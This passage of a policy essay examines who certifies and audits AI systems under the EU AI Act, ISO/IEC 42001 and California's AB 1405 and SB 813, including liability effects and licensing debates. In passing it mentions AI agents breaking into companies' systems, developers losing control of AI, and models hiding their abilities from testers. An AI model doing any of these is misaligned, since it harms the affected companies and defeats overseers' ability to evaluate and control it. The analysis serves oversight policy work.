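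*Article 43*, in the AI Act Service Desk's text, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" to a system. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes the provider described in advance do not count as substantial. The rule is sensible, but the provider will usually be the first to decide whether an update is substantial, and it has an incentive to decide that it isn't.

Finally, the provider itself signs an EU declaration of conformity, accepting legal responsibility for the system's compliance, and adds the CE mark, which lets it sell the system across the EU. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the mark. The mark on a self-assessed system has no number, but most customers will probably miss the difference.

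*Article 44* also obliges a notified body to suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate if it finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline. The body must give reasons, and the provider can appeal. Certificates are also at risk when the notified body itself loses its designation, though its clients may have done nothing wrong. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36*, their certificates can remain provisionally valid if the national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body agrees in writing to take immediate responsibility and finish its own assessment within 12 months.

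### How few systems need a notified body

Most high-risk systems never go through this process. For seven of the eight listed areas, Article 43 prescribes "internal control", in which the provider assesses itself. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its design and development process matches the documentation. Software that ranks job applicants or assesses claims to public benefits can therefore go on sale without outside review.

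The legislators explained in the original Act that outside assessment should start small because professional certifiers knew about product safety but had little experience with AI or the different kinds of risk it poses. The Commission can extend it to the other seven areas later, taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. This is a fair argument for waiting, but certifiers will not gain much experience in areas where nobody has to hire them.

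Even providers of biometric systems can sometimes avoid a notified body by following *harmonised standards*, which are technical standards that European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Under Article 40, a provider that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity" once the EU's Official Journal has published the standard's reference. This means authorities assume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. A biometric provider that has applied harmonised standards for all the relevant requirements may choose between self-assessment and a notified body. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only some of them, it must use a notified body, unless the Commission has issued substitute specifications and the provider has followed them.

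Oddly, the rule requires outside assessment only when the assessor has no agreed standard to work from. One reasonable defence is that providers should not make judgements alone when there is no standard to guide them. But the rule also means that the first notified bodies for AI will have to do the hardest assessments.

They may have to do so for some time. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by its staff on 21 October 2026, records that the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. The standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management systems. That standard does not let the maker of the claims-line software assess itself, because self-assessment depends on standards for the system's own properties, such as accuracy and training data quality.

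The provider of AI inside a regulated product follows the procedure in the law on that product. Many medical devices already need a notified body, which will also have to examine the AI. However, the European Parliament and Council clarified in the Omnibus that adding a high-risk AI component does not by itself require a manufacturer to use a notified body. They also narrowed the class of high-risk components to exclude software used only for convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger people. They removed machinery from the Act's direct scope and left the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law.

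| What the provider sells | Who assesses it before sale | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric system, harmonised standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system, standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| System in one of the other seven areas | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
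| AI in a product such as a medical device | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose AI model | Nobody has to certify it | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

When police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.

The Omnibus set the 2027 and 2028 dates. The rules for the eight areas had been due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products a year later. The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late standards and to member states that had been slow to set up their authorities and assessment procedures. They also exempted systems already on the market by the new dates until the design changes significantly. Selling one unit in time is enough to exempt later units of the same design, so if the company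 sells its first copy of the claims-line software in November 2027, it can keep selling that version without a certificate.

#### Who has been designated so far

It is hard to say exactly how many bodies member states have designated for AI. *Article 35*, reproduced at compliance-ai-h.pages.dev, requires the Commission to keep a public list showing each body's number and approved activities. Other evidence suggests that there are very few. When legislators agreed on the Omnibus, Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, complained that almost two years for setting up national designation procedures had passed "largely unused". The association has an interest in easier approval for its members, but the legislators' own account of slow national preparations supports its complaint. It had already warned in October 2025 that a shortage of assessors could hinder the Act,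 as Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup*.

The testing company DEKRA is the clearest example of a firm preparing for this work. DEKRA (2026) announced in a March press release that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it for three kinds of biometric AI, including emotion recognition. It described itself as "now authorized to conduct conformity assessment" on them, and Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* called it the first officially authorised organisation. But accreditation only recognises competence. Under the Act, a firm may assess high-risk systems only after a notifying authority has designated it, and DEKRA's release does not mention a designation. Some readers will therefore have believed that DEKRA was officially authorised without being able to point to an authority that had designated it.

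To speed up approval, the European Parliament and Council allowed a firm to submit one application and go through one assessment under both the AI Act and the law on a product, where that law has a suitable procedure. A notified body for medical devices can also assess the AI in them under its existing approval, if the authority has already checked it against Article 31's rules on independence and competence. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by late January 2028, 18 months after the Omnibus took effect. The explanatory part of the Omnibus describes this temporary power to assess AI as itself lasting 18 months. On that reading, the power would end six months before the Act's rules for medical devices start to apply.

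### General-purpose models get no certificate

The developer in the biological-weapons example could not get an AI Act certificate for its model. The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Providers of the most capable ones must evaluate their models and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with making weapons, but no notified body has to confirm that they have done so.

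According to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these models by October 2026. The Commission instead refers developers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. Developers can use the Code to show that they are meeting their obligations, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity. The European Parliament and Council described such codes as having "limited legal effect".

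Developers that sign the Code's chapter on safety and security promise to have independent external evaluators test their models for each systemic risk, in addition to doing their own tests. Evaluators count as adequately qualified under the Code if they know the relevant risk well, have the skill and experience to evaluate models, protect information securely and agree to keep commercial secrets.

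A developer does not need outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already gone through the process. The second is when it searched early, for example through a public call, and could not find anyone suitable. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is understandable because qualified evaluators are scarce, but a developer that offers them poor terms could find it easier to use.

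The Code's criteria, like those in Article 31, cover expertise, independence and confidentiality. However, a public authority decides whether a firm is fit to assess the insurer's voice software and can later withdraw its approval, whereas under the Code the developer decides whether an evaluator is fit to test its model. The Commission may disagree with the developer afterwards, but the evaluator gains no official status that another developer or a buyer could look up.

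Article 92 of the Act also allows the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, to evaluate a model itself if the information from the developer is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation for it and may request access to the model, including its source code. The experts must have scientific or technical expertise in AI, be independent of AI providers, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. They are closer to investigators than certifiers because the Act gives them no power to issue a certificate if they find nothing wrong.

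#### When the developer also builds the product

A frontier developer may still need a certificate for a product it builds on its own model. Suppose the company that makes the voice software also trained the general-purpose model underneath it. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office supervises such a system, with exceptions for some areas such as products under EU safety law. If the system needs a third-party assessment, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and must entrust it to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can end the arrangement immediately if the body does the job badly.

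The provider still pays the notified body's fees directly. But it can no longer simply choose its assessor, the way an ordinary provider of biometric software can, and the assessor must satisfy the Commission to keep the work. This seems a better arrangement for large developers, whose business a testing firm would be especially reluctant to lose. Unfortunately, it will apply to very few systems, because it covers only those that already need outside assessment.

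The Omnibus also lets the AI Office appoint independent experts and auditors to help it monitor the systems it supervises after they go on sale. If a system is part of a very large online platform, the Office is to start from the audits already required by the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

### The private chain above ISO/IEC 42001

A developer that cannot get a certificate for its model can seek one for its management system. The usual standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. It requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people, and decide how to deal with them. The company must then check whether its arrangements work and correct them if they don't. An annex lists controls, such as keeping records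 of data sources, and the company must justify any it leaves out.

The company decides which activities the certificate covers and how much risk it will accept, so two companies with the same certificate may have submitted very different parts of their business to the certifier.

ISO writes standards, but independent certifiers audit companies against them and issue the certificates. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for these certifiers, whether they are auditing a company's management of quality, information security or AI. The auditors first review the documents and judge whether the company is ready. On a second visit they check whether staff follow the procedures. Someone who was not on the audit team then decides whether to grant the certificate. The auditors return at least once a year and repeat the full audit after three years. A certifier may not offer consultancy on management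 systems, since it would then be auditing its own advice.

ISO/IEC 42006:2025 adds requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems, including what their auditors need to know about AI and how to calculate the time an audit needs. It was published in July 2025, after the first certificates had been issued. In January 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that the certification firm Schellman had certified its AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001. ANAB, an American accreditation body, had accredited Schellman, but neither of them could yet use the finished standard for AI certifiers.

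An accreditation body such as ANAB or the Dutch Accreditation Council examines certifiers' records and staff and watches some of their auditors at work. Each EU country has one national accreditation body. *AI-Sicherheitszertifizierung*, an article in a German trade magazine, describes how the national bodies review one another through a network called European co-operation for Accreditation. This peer review takes the place of a final authority above them.

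A firm can sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without accreditation, so a buyer has to look for the accreditor's mark to tell whether the issuer is accredited. The certificate also does not replace an assessment under the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of the EU's harmonised standards, so following it creates no presumption of conformity with the Act.

### What checking the checker adds

The main argument for these chains is that each body checks the one below it. A buyer cannot judge hundreds of certifiers, but can learn which accreditation bodies are reliable. A certifier that approves everyone risks losing its accreditation or designation, and therefore the clients who need a recognised certificate. The accreditor can compare the many certifiers whose work it sees, which no single client can do. If one body fails, the body above it can in principle suspend it without disrupting the rest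 of the system.

All this depends on whether the party above examines the work or only records of it. An accreditor that reads the certifier's files will find a missing signature more easily than a bad judgement. Adding more parties to the chain can make oversight worse if each one relaxes because another is checking. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone while a notified body was approving its quality system.

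A further objection to ISO/IEC 42001 certificates would apply even if every organisation involved did excellent work. The accreditor examines the certifier, the certifier examines the developer's procedures, and the developer examines the model. This means only the developer has to test whether the model helps people make biological weapons.

Some invented numbers show how this limits the value of the upper links. Suppose two-thirds of developers manage AI risks well and 15% of them sell a dangerous model, while 30% of the badly managed third do. Overall, 20% of developers sell a dangerous model. A perfect certifier would approve only the well-managed companies, so a buyer who saw a certificate could lower the estimate from 20% to 15%. A sloppy certifier that also approved half of the badly managed companies would lower it only to 18%. Perfect accreditation could at best turn the sloppy certifier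 into the perfect one, which would reduce the risk from 18% to 15%. Reducing it further would require someone to learn more about the model.

The size of the effect depends on how closely good management and safe models go together, and the connection may be stronger than in these numbers. Many failures have organisational causes, such as an engineer releasing a new version without repeating the tests. A certifier who visits every year may notice that this keeps happening, while a tester who examines one version would not. This is a good reason to certify management systems, but it does not justify using the certificate as evidence about a particular model.

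To prevent that mistake, ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certified companies to put the certifier's mark on a product or use it in any way that suggests the product conforms to a standard. The developer that advertised its chatbot as "certified safe" would break this rule if it used the mark in that advertising, and the certifier could demand a correction and ultimately withdraw the certificate.

The objection is weaker against notified bodies, because Annex VII requires them to examine the particular system's documentation as well as the company's procedures, and allows them to run tests. Their certificates can therefore provide evidence about the system itself, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate cannot. But the AI Act does not require this examination for a general-purpose model that might help someone grow a pathogen, even though it does for software that detects anger on an insurer's claims line.

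## Registration, designation and licensing of AI auditors in American states

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about the people who offer AI audits. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. SB 813 allows the state to designate some of them as independent verification organisations (IVOs), a title for auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. California does not require developers to have their general-purpose models audited. A law firm's article, republished on the legal commentary site Mondaq, calls California the first American state to regulate who may audit AI.

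### Three strengths of permission

Registration is the weakest form of official permission. The auditor gives its details to the state, which puts them on a list. With designation, an official also decides that the auditor meets certain criteria, but auditors without the title can still do the same work. A licence is stronger because working without one is unlawful, and the authority that granted it can revoke it.

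A doctor's licence shows that a medical board has checked the doctor's training, and it bars unlicensed people from practising. California has split these two functions between its two laws. From 2029, AB 1405 will make it unlawful to carry out certain audits without registering, so registration will have the legal force of a licence, but the state will not test anyone's competence first. Under SB 813, the state does judge an IVO's competence before designating it, but the designation gives the IVO no exclusive right to any work. Even with both laws in force, a developer can lawfully hire an auditor whose competence no official has examined.

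### AB 1405: registering to sell an audit

AB 1405 applies to a *covered AI audit*. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company has set up for an AI system and needs in order to comply with state law.

Another California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the developer in the biological-weapons example promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help with pathogens before releasing it, an auditor who checks whether staff ran those tests is conducting a covered audit, because the company needs that process to comply with the law. A biologist who puts several hundred questions to the model and reports its score is probably not conducting a covered audit,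 because she is measuring the model rather than the company's controls. Her work is harder to classify if she tests the filter that blocks dangerous answers, since a filter could count as a "system" that the company set up for the model.

An earlier version of the definition covered only audits required by a state statute, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted version also covers voluntary audits of compliance controls, which matters because neither of the new laws requires a developer to have an audit.

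Auditors register with California's Government Operations Agency, which will run both schemes. An auditor must give its name and contact details, list the California laws under which it audits and any certifications or accreditations it holds, and describe its services in at most 500 words. It must also file a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. It may black out trade secrets. The auditor pays an annual fee, capped at the reasonable cost of running the scheme, and must report important changes within 90 days.

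The agency then issues a registration number and publishes the information, with a notice that registration is not an endorsement by the state. The law does not require an examination or a minimum amount of experience, and an auditor can register without any certifications. The operating procedure is likely to be the most useful part of the file because a specialist can read it and judge whether the auditor's methods make sense, but most buyers will only be able to confirm that the auditor has filed one.

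#### What registered auditors must do

A registered auditor must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. Its team must collectively have the knowledge, skills and any specialised expertise the audit requires. It may not examine its own work, or accept a client if the auditor has an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Individual auditors may not look for a job with the client during the audit, and anyone who worked for the client on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months may not join the team. The auditor must keep its evidence for ten years and may not punish employees who report violations.

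After each audit, the auditor gives the client a signed report stating the scope, the results and the evidence for them, whether the client follows its own safety protocols, and what would reasonably fix any deficiencies. The report must also describe the audit's limitations, including anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access. In the case of the clean report that left out internal models, this rule would require the auditor to disclose the gap if the agreed scope included those models and the developer refused to show them, but not if the two had agreed from the start to leave them out.

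The report goes to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. People outside the company will be able to look up the auditor but may not be able to read its findings.

Certified public accountants and accounting firms with California licences must also register to do covered audits, but the law presumes that they meet its independence and competence rules if they comply with accountancy law and their profession's standards. It makes a similar presumption about their reports, which must still address the subjects the law requires. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures.

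This arrangement is defensible because accountants already have detailed rules on independence and a board that can discipline them. Their professional code also requires competence, so an accountant who knows nothing about language models should not accept work that requires that knowledge. But the presumption seems to extend to any further standards the agency adopts for AI auditors. If the agency later required training in model evaluation, accounting firms could argue that they already satisfied the rule. The agency might reply that the presumption depends on complying with "all applicable professional standards", and that these include its own.

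#### The ban from 2029

Under AB 1405, from 1 January 2029, no person may "offer, sell, or conduct" a covered AI audit without being registered. Registered auditors must show their registration number in all advertising for these audits. If a registered auditor breaks the rules, the agency can refer the case to the Attorney General. It can also remove the auditor from the register, after giving written notice and a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. AB 1405 sets no specific fine for auditing without registering.

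The ban's scope is not entirely clear. Read literally, it could apply to a university researcher who checks on her own initiative whether a developer follows its safety framework, or to the developer's internal audit team. However, the law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses AI "on behalf of a third party", and only AI auditors can register. Legislators very probably did not mean to ban work by people who cannot register, so a court would probably read the ban more narrowly. The agency could use its power to write regulations to settle the question before 2029.

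### SB 813: designation as an IVO

The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the agency has designated as having "demonstrated expertise" in assessing an AI system's risks and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. Anthropic, which supported the bill, told legislators in a letter that the laws differ because auditors assess the internal controls that a company needs for legal compliance, while IVOs can assess the models themselves. In the biological-weapons example, an IVO could be the organisation that writes the questions about pathogens, removes the model's safeguards and measures how well it answers.

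An applicant must send the agency four things: its qualifications, information that addresses the agency's criteria, the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and whatever documents the agency needs to check the application. The agency has to write the criteria, and SB 813 lists four that it must consider at a minimum:

- whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system in operation and identify suitable metrics and methods
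- whether it employs or otherwise engages people with enough technical expertise
- whether it identifies and manages conflicts of interest, including financial ones (it may take market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but not fees that depend on the result)
- whether it is free from the assessed company's control and does not depend on the company for its operations or management

These criteria list topics more than they set standards. SB 813 doesn't specify how much expertise is "sufficient" for testing whether a model helps people grow pathogens. It allows the agency to ask for staff with laboratory experience, a record of published evaluations or a practical test on a model with a known flaw, but requires none of these. Article 31 of the EU's AI Act leaves notifying authorities with much the same problem.

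The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must take account of failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations in the application or audit reports, conflicts of interest that impair independence, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. Including cybersecurity is sensible because an IVO may hold details of successful attacks on a model's safeguards that would be useful to a criminal.

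Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the Legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's standards and methods and describes any changes to the information in its application, or to governance or funding that bear on its independence. The IVO may redact material to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must keep the full version for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what it removed and why. SB 813 does not require these reports to include the results of the IVO's assessments.

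The agency must post a prominent notice that the state does not recommend or endorse any AI system or model by publishing its criteria. The notice is accurate, because no official will have examined the developer's model. But the value of the title "state-designated" depends on people trusting the state's choice of IVOs, and a developer whose model has passed an assessment by one of these organisations will benefit from that trust. Many customers will probably still assume that the state endorses the model.

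SB 813 is also drafted inconsistently. It defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits, which are audits of compliance controls. Yet a later clause provides that an IVO need not audit legal compliance. The clause seems meant to let organisations that only test models qualify, which fits Anthropic's reading. The Mondaq article describes IVO designation as a second tier on top of registration under AB 1405, but a testing organisation that never does covered audits would have no obvious reason to register.

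#### The standards that dropped out

Earlier versions of SB 813 gave the state a larger role. Under the spring 2025 text, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies, called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", for three years at a time. Each body would have submitted a plan for reducing risk, then certified models and withdrawn certificates from those that fell short. The Attorney General could have revoked a body's designation if a model it certified caused significant harm.

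By mid-2026, the bill provided for a state commission that would write its own standards for auditing AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described two tiers, a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard" that would have covered a system's safety, reliability, security and foreseeable risks. The Assembly's fiscal staff expected ongoing costs of an unknown amount, probably tens of millions of dollars. In August, legislators removed the commission and the duty to write standards. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, reprints the enacted text beneath a summary that still describes the commission.

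As enacted, SB 813 requires the agency to look at existing standards when it writes its criteria and to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each IVO then proposes its own methods. This approach is cheaper and lets methods change quickly, but two IVOs could examine the same model by different methods and reach different conclusions about how much help with pathogens is too much.

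### What an audit is worth in court

The most disputed question about SB 813 was what legal protection an audit should give a developer facing a lawsuit, and the answer changed several times.

Suppose an untrained man uses a developer's AI model to grow a pathogen in his garage that makes his neighbour ill. She sues the developer for negligence. A state-designated body had certified the model, and the certificate was valid when she was infected. Her lawyer has emails in which engineers warn that the model's filter fails when users phrase questions in a certain way, and a manager postpones the fix until after a product launch.

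Under the version of 26 March 2025, a certificate in force at the time of the injury would have been an affirmative defence to liability. The developer would have had to prove that it held the certificate, but the neighbour would then have lost, whatever was in the emails. The only exception was for claims of intentional misconduct, and postponing a repair looks more like carelessness. The certifier's judgement would in effect have replaced the jury's, even if the certifier had never heard about the faulty filter.

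Under the 1 May 2025 text, the court would have applied a rebuttable presumption that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care. The plaintiff could have rebutted it with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption. The emails are evidence of that kind, so the neighbour's case could have gone ahead. Without them she would probably have lost, but a negligence plaintiff normally has to prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption would have helped the developer less than it seems. It might have mattered more before trial, since a lawyer who is paid only after a win may turn down cases against developers of certified models. The Senate's fiscal staff thought it might instead encourage people to sue.

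The presumption was also narrower because it concerned only whether the developer had taken reasonable care, which is not the issue in every injury case. A court can hold the maker of a defective product liable even if the maker was careful. If the neighbour had been able to bring such a claim, the defence in the March version would have blocked it, but the presumption would not.

The 5 January 2026 version of the bill removed the presumption and put no provision in its place. A developer could still have offered the certificate as evidence, and the judge would have applied the ordinary rules.

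Under the enacted version, in place from 2 July 2026, the fact that someone has performed an audit following a standard "identified under this chapter" is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the lawsuit. The developer can tell the jury that it hired an auditor, as careful companies do, and the neighbour can ask what the auditor found.

The wording refers to an audit that someone has performed, whether or not the developer passed. If the auditor had reported the faulty filter and described how to fix it, as AB 1405 requires in a covered audit, the report would be some of the neighbour's best evidence. The law firm writing on Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. That seems right when a developer has acted on the auditor's findings. When it has ignored them, the audit will weaken its defence, which may discourage the least careful developers from commissioning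 one.

It is also unclear which audits count. SB 813 tells the agency to identify existing standards while writing its criteria for IVOs, but not to publish a list of standards for audits. The provision does not require the auditor to be an IVO. The July text referred to an audit "performed on the system or model", but legislators removed those words in August, so an audit of the company's procedures might count even in a case about what the model did. The provision may change little in practice, because a judge would probably have let the jury hear about a relevant audit without it.

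Fewer organisations opposed the final version of SB 813. CalMatters lists Consumer Attorneys of California, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the California Chamber of Commerce among the groups that opposed the bill at some stage. By 30 August 2026, Senate staff recorded only one opponent, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association for software companies. The bill passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate by 37 to 0. It is hard to tell how much of this decline in opposition came from removing legal protection for developers, because legislators had also dropped the commission.

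### The new deadlines

Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Newsom of California shortened the timetable in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He cited recent cases in which people had apparently tried to use AI to make biological weapons and AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

| Task | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend changes to AI safety law | None | 16 November 2026 |
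| Publish the application requirements, criteria and procedures for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the register of auditors, set fees and create a way to report misconduct | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Start issuing registration numbers and publishing auditors' details | From 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban on unregistered covered audits | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

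The Mondaq article gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the date for the register, but the order sets 1 December. For 13 months after that date, auditors will be able to register, but unregistered competitors can still operate lawfully. AB 1405 will be a true registration scheme until the ban on unregistered auditors makes registration compulsory, which gives the agency some time to see who applies.

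### From a voluntary title to required verification

The order also asked the agency to study four possible changes to the law. One would make large frontier developers host IVOs in their laboratories for periodic audits and evaluations, which would bring the IVOs closer to the long-term presence that Brundage and colleagues describe at AAL-3. Another would have outsiders verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. A third would require a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an IVO would check continually, and a fourth would broaden the duty to report incidents in which developers lose control of an AI system.

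The agency consulted the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The Governor's office announced the results on 18 November in a press release, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations are that:

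- the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies
- companies should have to undergo independent safety testing and verification during training, development and deployment
- companies should report more kinds of incident and have verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- the state should have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input

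The Legislature would have to enact these proposals. If it did, and reserved the required verification for designated IVOs, SB 813's voluntary title would become a full licence. A developer could not lawfully release a model without an IVO's verification, and an organisation that lost its designation would lose the right to do that work. The agency would also have to define "sufficient technical expertise" precisely, because too low a standard would let incompetent verifiers clear dangerous models, while too high a standard might leave too few IVOs to examine every model at every stage.

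The first recommendation would also restore the state-set baseline that legislators removed from SB 813 in August. The Governor's order had raised the possibility of verification under standards that an IVO judged to be adequate. An IVO would then have helped decide what counted as safe enough and also whether its client had met that test, which would have given developers a reason to look for the IVO with the easiest standards. Having the state set the baseline removes much of that incentive, but it also brings back the difficulty and cost of writing the standards, which the earlier estimate put at tens of millions of dollars.

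#### Illinois starts from the other end

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028 and defines who is qualified to conduct them. California has so far regulated auditors without requiring anyone to hire one.

When a state keeps an official list of auditors, an official has already decided who belongs on it. If a statute only defines who qualifies, the developer has to decide whether a firm meets the definition, and any mistake may come to light only when a regulator or court examines the audit. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models puts developers in the same position when they choose outside evaluators. A definition is quicker to introduce than a list and doesn't leave auditors waiting for approval, but the developer interprets it first and, as the auditor's client, may prefer a generous reading.

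The order also affects the market. Under SB 315, auditors will have customers in 2028 even if developers see no benefit in being audited. California's IVOs may get little work unless insurers, buyers or courts start to reward their title. But California will have had time to examine auditors' qualifications before the law forces developers to rely on them. If audits become mandatory before there are enough competent auditors, weak ones could fill the gap.

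### Should a state decide who may audit AI?

The usual argument for state gatekeeping is that buyers cannot judge the quality of an audit, which lets poor auditors undercut good ones, so the state should set a minimum standard for entering the profession.

In a hypothetical example, a thorough audit costs $500,000 and a superficial one costs $100,000. An insurer that could tell them apart would cut a developer's premium by $600,000 for the thorough audit and $50,000 for the superficial one. Because it can't, it assumes that half of all audits are thorough and offers everyone the average discount, $325,000. A developer then loses $175,000 by buying the thorough audit but gains $225,000 by buying the superficial one, so developers switch to the superficial audit. Once the insurer notices, it cuts the discount to $50,000, which is less than the superficial audit costs. Developers then stop buying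 audits, even though everyone would have been better off with thorough ones.

If the state kept superficial auditors out, the insurer could safely offer $600,000, and the developer would gain $100,000 from a thorough audit. But if the entry rules and the resulting weaker competition raised the price of that audit by $150,000, to $650,000, a developer with a choice would not buy it. Strict entry rules can therefore destroy a voluntary market they were meant to save. They are easier to defend once the law requires audits, because developers then have to buy one anyway and, without the rules, would be tempted to buy the cheapest.

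The premise about buyers is true of the general public and most insurers, but less true of developers, whose staff often know more about testing models than the auditor does. A developer may knowingly buy an audit because it is superficial. An entry test would not fully solve this problem, because a competent auditor may still be lenient with a client that chose it and pays its fees.

Poor auditors can undercut good ones more easily when customers do not know auditors' reputations. Only a few organisations test frontier models, and researchers read their reports closely, so a careless evaluation could damage an organisation's reputation for years. A hospital or small company buying an audit of a recruitment tool will rarely hear which auditors are careless. Undercutting is therefore more likely in the wider audit market than at the frontier, although mistakes at the frontier could do the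 most harm.

Even if both premises are true, the state could give buyers a reliable signal and let them decide, rather than exclude anyone. This is the idea behind SB 813. In the example, the insurer could offer the full discount only for audits by IVOs, and superficial auditors would have no reason to stay in the market. This works as long as the people who rely on the audit have a say in who performs it. The best argument for a licence is that a signal does little for the neighbour in the injury case, who had no contract with the developer and no chance to insist on an IVO.

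The ban in AB 1405 mainly sets minimum standards of openness and independence. The bill will exclude auditors who refuse to disclose their methods, and it gives the agency grounds to remove those with serious conflicts of interest. It will exclude an honest auditor who files a poor operating procedure only if somebody complains and the agency concludes that the team lacked the necessary skills.

#### Are the standards too immature?

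The BSA argued that a state framework for IVOs was premature because AI assurance is still developing, and that SB 813 lacks adequate safeguards for IVOs' competence and credibility. It said California should build on national and international standards and accreditation. It also said developers can use established tools, such as impact assessments and risk management programmes, without the problems it sees in third-party audits.

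The BSA has an interest in this outcome because its members would include many of the companies under audit, but the point about immaturity is serious. An official can check whether an applicant has a laboratory or a conflict-of-interest policy. Checking whether the applicant's tests would reveal a model that hides its abilities is much harder, because specialists disagree about how to test for this. An agency without a good test of competence may choose organisations with impressive paperwork, and buyers will then trust them more than they should. The executive order increases this risk by giving the agency only about seven and a half months to publish its criteria.

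Even so, the objection is stronger against licensing, where premature standards would decide who may work, than against the designation in SB 813. If the agency chooses badly under the bill as it stands, better evaluators can continue to work without the title, and developers can continue to hire them. The agency must also review its criteria regularly and, where practicable, align them with existing professional standards, which is close to what the BSA asked for. The BSA's preferred alternatives, impact assessments and risk management programmes, do not replace an outside check because companies usually carry them out themselves. People who need reassurance about biological weapons would again have to rely on the developer's own account.

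The BSA also feared that the clause about lawsuits would turn voluntary audits into "a de facto expectation". A plaintiff's lawyer might ask why a developer had no audit when its competitors did. SB 813 rules out liability based solely on failing to comply with a standard, but a jury could still draw conclusions from the lack of an audit. Whether this is a drawback depends on the quality of the audits, since an inexpensive audit bought just to show a jury gives the company a legal precaution but does very little for the public.

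#### Who might be kept out?

NTIA warned that requiring credentials for auditors can narrow participation. Some of the people best placed to find problems in AI systems are academics, small non-profits and investigative journalists, who may not have the money or legal staff to apply for official status. A credential requirement can also favour established firms and the methods they already use.

This risk is currently small for IVOs. SB 813 expressly includes academic institutions and non-profits, and nobody needs the title to test a model. AB 1405 requires little more than a fee and some documents, which a university laboratory could manage. The greater danger is the uncertain scope of the ban. A researcher who suspects a developer is breaking its published safety framework might drop the investigation if her university's lawyers think it could count as an unlawful audit. The agency could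 remove most of this risk with a short regulation exempting research, journalism and internal reviews.

The warning would matter more if the November recommendations became law. A three-person team of biologists might be the best in the country at testing whether a model helps with pathogens, yet be unable to follow a company's models through every stage of training and release. If only large organisations could meet the conditions for becoming an IVO, the state might lose that expertise just as it made verification compulsory. The state could license a lead verifier and let it bring in unlicensed specialists. SB 813 already leaves room for this, because an IVO can meet the technical expertise criterion with people it engages but does not employ.

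## Assurance without a designated authority

A developer can invite any outsiders it likes to test its model, without waiting for California or an EU member state to approve them. These testers may have no official title, so their standing depends on how others judge their work.

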